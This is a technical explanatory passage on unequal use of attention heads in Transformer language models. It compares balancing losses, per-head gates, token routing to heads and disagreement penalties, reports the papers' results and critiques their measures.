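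Newer models give heads a more direct way to switch off. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, which absorbs attention without producing any output. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by an explicit gate.

### Measuring the imbalance

Fu, Zeng and colleagues score a head's importance by averaging its gate over all tokens in a batch. They measure imbalance in a layer by the coefficient of variation (CV) of these scores, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. They then average the CV over layers. Four heads with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a CV of about 1.15, and four heads with equal scores have a CV of zero.

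In models of 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, the CV rose early in training and then levelled off. It rose fastest with explicit gates and more gradually with the other two kinds of attention. The researchers propose that collapse requires a working gate. An explicit gate exists from the start, but in an ordinary Transformer, some heads can become idle only after the first token's value shrinks and a sink forms.

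However, part of this order follows from the definition. Before sinks form, hardly any head puts much weight on the first token, so all the scores are close to 1 and the CV is close to zero, even if the heads' outputs already differ greatly in size or usefulness.

Head scores were more unequal in larger trained models in the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The scores came from 500 school mathematics problems, so heads that specialize in other material would appear unused.

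A model's design, as well as chance, may give some heads an early advantage. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* found that, in BLOOM language models of four sizes, collapse is concentrated in the heads to which ALiBi assigns the steepest penalties for distance. If the position scheme causes the collapse, changing the scheme is a more direct remedy than dropping heads at random.

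### Adding a balancing loss for heads

Having described heads as experts with gates, Fu, Zeng and colleagues borrowed the usual remedy for unequal experts. They added this term to the training loss:

L_aux = λ Σ N · CV²

The sum runs over layers, N is the number of heads in a layer, and λ is 0.0001. For the four unequal heads above, the term is about 0.0005. The term involves no discrete choice, unlike the loss for expert routers, so its gradient reaches the gates directly. Common fast attention code already computes most of what the term requires, and training took less than 2% longer.

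They trained models from scratch, with and without the term, on 20 tokens of educational web text per parameter. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Kind of attention | 0.6B, before and after | 1B, before and after | 2B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.54 → 40.82 | 42.59 → 43.35 | 45.46 → 46.83 |
| Learned sink | 40.31 → 41.11 | 43.27 → 43.75 | 46.35 → 46.50 |
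| Explicit gate | 40.43 → 41.35 | 42.69 → 43.98 | 46.30 → 47.70 |

The loss raised scores in all nine cases, by an average of 0.94 points, and also improved text prediction in each, by about 0.4%. Individual scores are noisy, so the consistency across nine pairs of models is more convincing than any single gain. In the smallest ordinary model, for example, over a quarter of the gain comes from solving six more of the 164 HumanEval programming problems.

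These results are the best evidence that reducing imbalance can improve a language model in the setting where ordinary dropout fails, but they are weaker evidence about why. Training directly minimizes the CV, so a lower CV shows only that the optimization worked. A head can raise its gate by moving attention from the first token to others that are no more useful. Fu, Zeng and colleagues did not remove heads from the balanced models to see whether each one had become more important to the predictions.

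They did find that head activity in the balanced models varied more with the kind of text. This is possible because the loss compares averages over a batch, so two heads can have the same average gate while one is active on code and the other on prose.

Balancing heads is harder after pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with the same loss, the dominant heads kept their high scores and nearly all the others rose to match. They call this head pinning. They then exempted the most active heads in each layer and balanced only the rest. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised average accuracy on reasoning tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points in three models, and on long texts by 1.3 to 4.7 points. Some scores fell, including Llama-3.1-8B's on TriviaQA, which dropped from 46.3 to 41.8.

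### Letting heads switch off

A balancing loss discourages heads from staying idle. Another approach makes it easier for them to be idle when they have nothing to add. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate computed from the current token:

output = σ(xW) · head(x)

They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and compared gates with simply adding heads.

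| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 million | 5.953 |
| One gate for each head | 1.6 million | 5.792 |
| One gate for each number in a head's output | 201 million | 5.761 |

Adding one gate per head lowered perplexity about three times as much as adding 16 heads, with less than a hundredth as many new parameters. Using a separate gate for every number reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the extra nonlinear step and partly to the gates often being close to zero.

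Gates therefore improve a model without making its heads equally active. In the experiments by Fu, Zeng and colleagues, heads became unequal fastest in the gated models. A model without attention sinks can still have idle heads, because the gate can do what the sink did before.

In the single-layer theory of Sagitova and colleagues, leftover heads add noise, which offers a reason why switching heads off can help. A fixed learned weight for each head cannot fully remove this noise because the weight is the same for every input. They designed a version of softmax that normalizes each head by the scores of all the heads, so that a head with weak evidence contributes little, and showed that it reaches the lowest possible error. On this account, a head should sometimes be idle, and forcing every head to contribute to every token would do harm.

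### Routing tokens to heads

Balancing can be combined with switching heads off, because a head that is off for most tokens can still process as many tokens as the other heads. In *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*, Fu, Wang and Li (2026) built a model in which a router sends each token to 8 of 32 heads per layer. Each head attends only among the tokens it receives, and a balancing loss evens out the number of tokens per head.

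After training on 24 billion tokens, the routed model averaged 40.47 on ten tests, compared with 39.73 for a model with all 32 heads active and 37.78 for one with only eight heads. Its lead over the 32-head model comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the other nine tests, it was 0.1 points behind on average. It matched the full model even though each head processed only about a quarter of the tokens. Heads can evidently do without much of the training signal when a router chooses which tokens they miss, but the same may not hold when the dropping is random.

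Fu, Wang and Li also compared three ways to balance the heads. The loss used in Switch Transformers gave an average of 41.24, a CV-based loss gave 40.47, and adjustable bonuses without a loss gave 39.82. They used one setting for each method, so better tuning could change the order. After training with balancing, most heads in the layer they examined were active on close to 25% of tokens, with clear differences between tasks.

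### Penalizing similar heads

An older approach tries to make heads different from one another. Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, rewarded translation models for low similarity between heads. They compared the heads' values, their attention weights or their outputs. For outputs, the term that training maximizes is

D = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(Oᵢ, Oⱼ)

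where H is the number of heads and cos is the cosine of the angle between two heads' outputs.

In the encoder of a Chinese–English model, the output term raised BLEU from 24.13 to 24.78, the value term raised it to 24.64, and the attention-weight term to 24.42. Using all three together gave 24.60. Applying the output term to all kinds of attention raised BLEU from 27.64 to 28.51 for a base English–German model and from 28.58 to 29.28 for a large one. It also made training the base Chinese–English model 12% slower.

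The gains are similar in size to DropHead's, but it is doubtful that they came from heads doing different jobs. Li, Tu and colleagues report disagreement as exp(D), which the output term raised from 0.881 to 0.997. They take 0.997 to mean that the outputs are almost perpendicular. But the sum includes each head's similarity to itself, so eight perpendicular outputs would score exp(−1/8), or 0.882. By this measure, the heads were about perpendicular before any penalty, and the penalty pushed their outputs in partly opposite directions. They also compare the outputs before the final matrix, when each head still has its own arbitrary coordinates.

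Their evidence that nearly all heads attend to the same positions has a similar problem. The baseline scored only 0.007 for disagreement in attention, but their formula adds up the overlap between heads across the whole sentence and again includes each head's overlap with itself. In a 40-token sentence, eight heads that each attended to a single, different word would also score 0.007.

*Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game* (Chakrabarti and Balachundar, 2026) compared this 2018 penalty with two newer ones while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B. Scores on tests of false or unsupported answers improved by 8.0% with the paper's combined method and 1.5% with the 2018 penalty, while knowledge scores hardly changed. With the combined method, some groups of heads became more strongly linked and the links between groups stayed about the same on average, so the heads did not all become less alike.

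### What each method enforces

The methods address different parts of the problem, so success at one is no guarantee of the others.

| Method | What training enforces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping heads or layers | The model works without parts chosen at random | A few parts dominate and the rest are backups |
| Balancing loss on gates | Heads in a layer have similar average gates | Active heads add little that is useful |
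| Disagreement penalty | Heads have different outputs or attention patterns | Some heads differ but hardly matter |
| Gate for each head | No particular division of work | The same heads stay off for nearly every token |
| Routing with a balancing loss | Heads process similar numbers of tokens | Some heads add much less per token than others |

No published experiment appears to compare head dropping with a balancing loss, a disagreement penalty or gates in the same language model. Chakrabarti and Balachundar compared penalties but did not include dropout, and Fu, Wang and Li compared balancing methods only with one another. The studies of single-pass pretraining compared training with and without dropout, or layer dropping with other ways to save computation.

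The closest comparison is between methods for training attention branches, not heads. When Benfeghoul and colleagues converted models to hybrid attention, training the neglected branch on its own objective kept it in use at least as well as randomly dropping the dominant branch. A similar test for heads would train one model with head dropping and another with a balancing loss, using the same text and computing time, and then remove heads from both.
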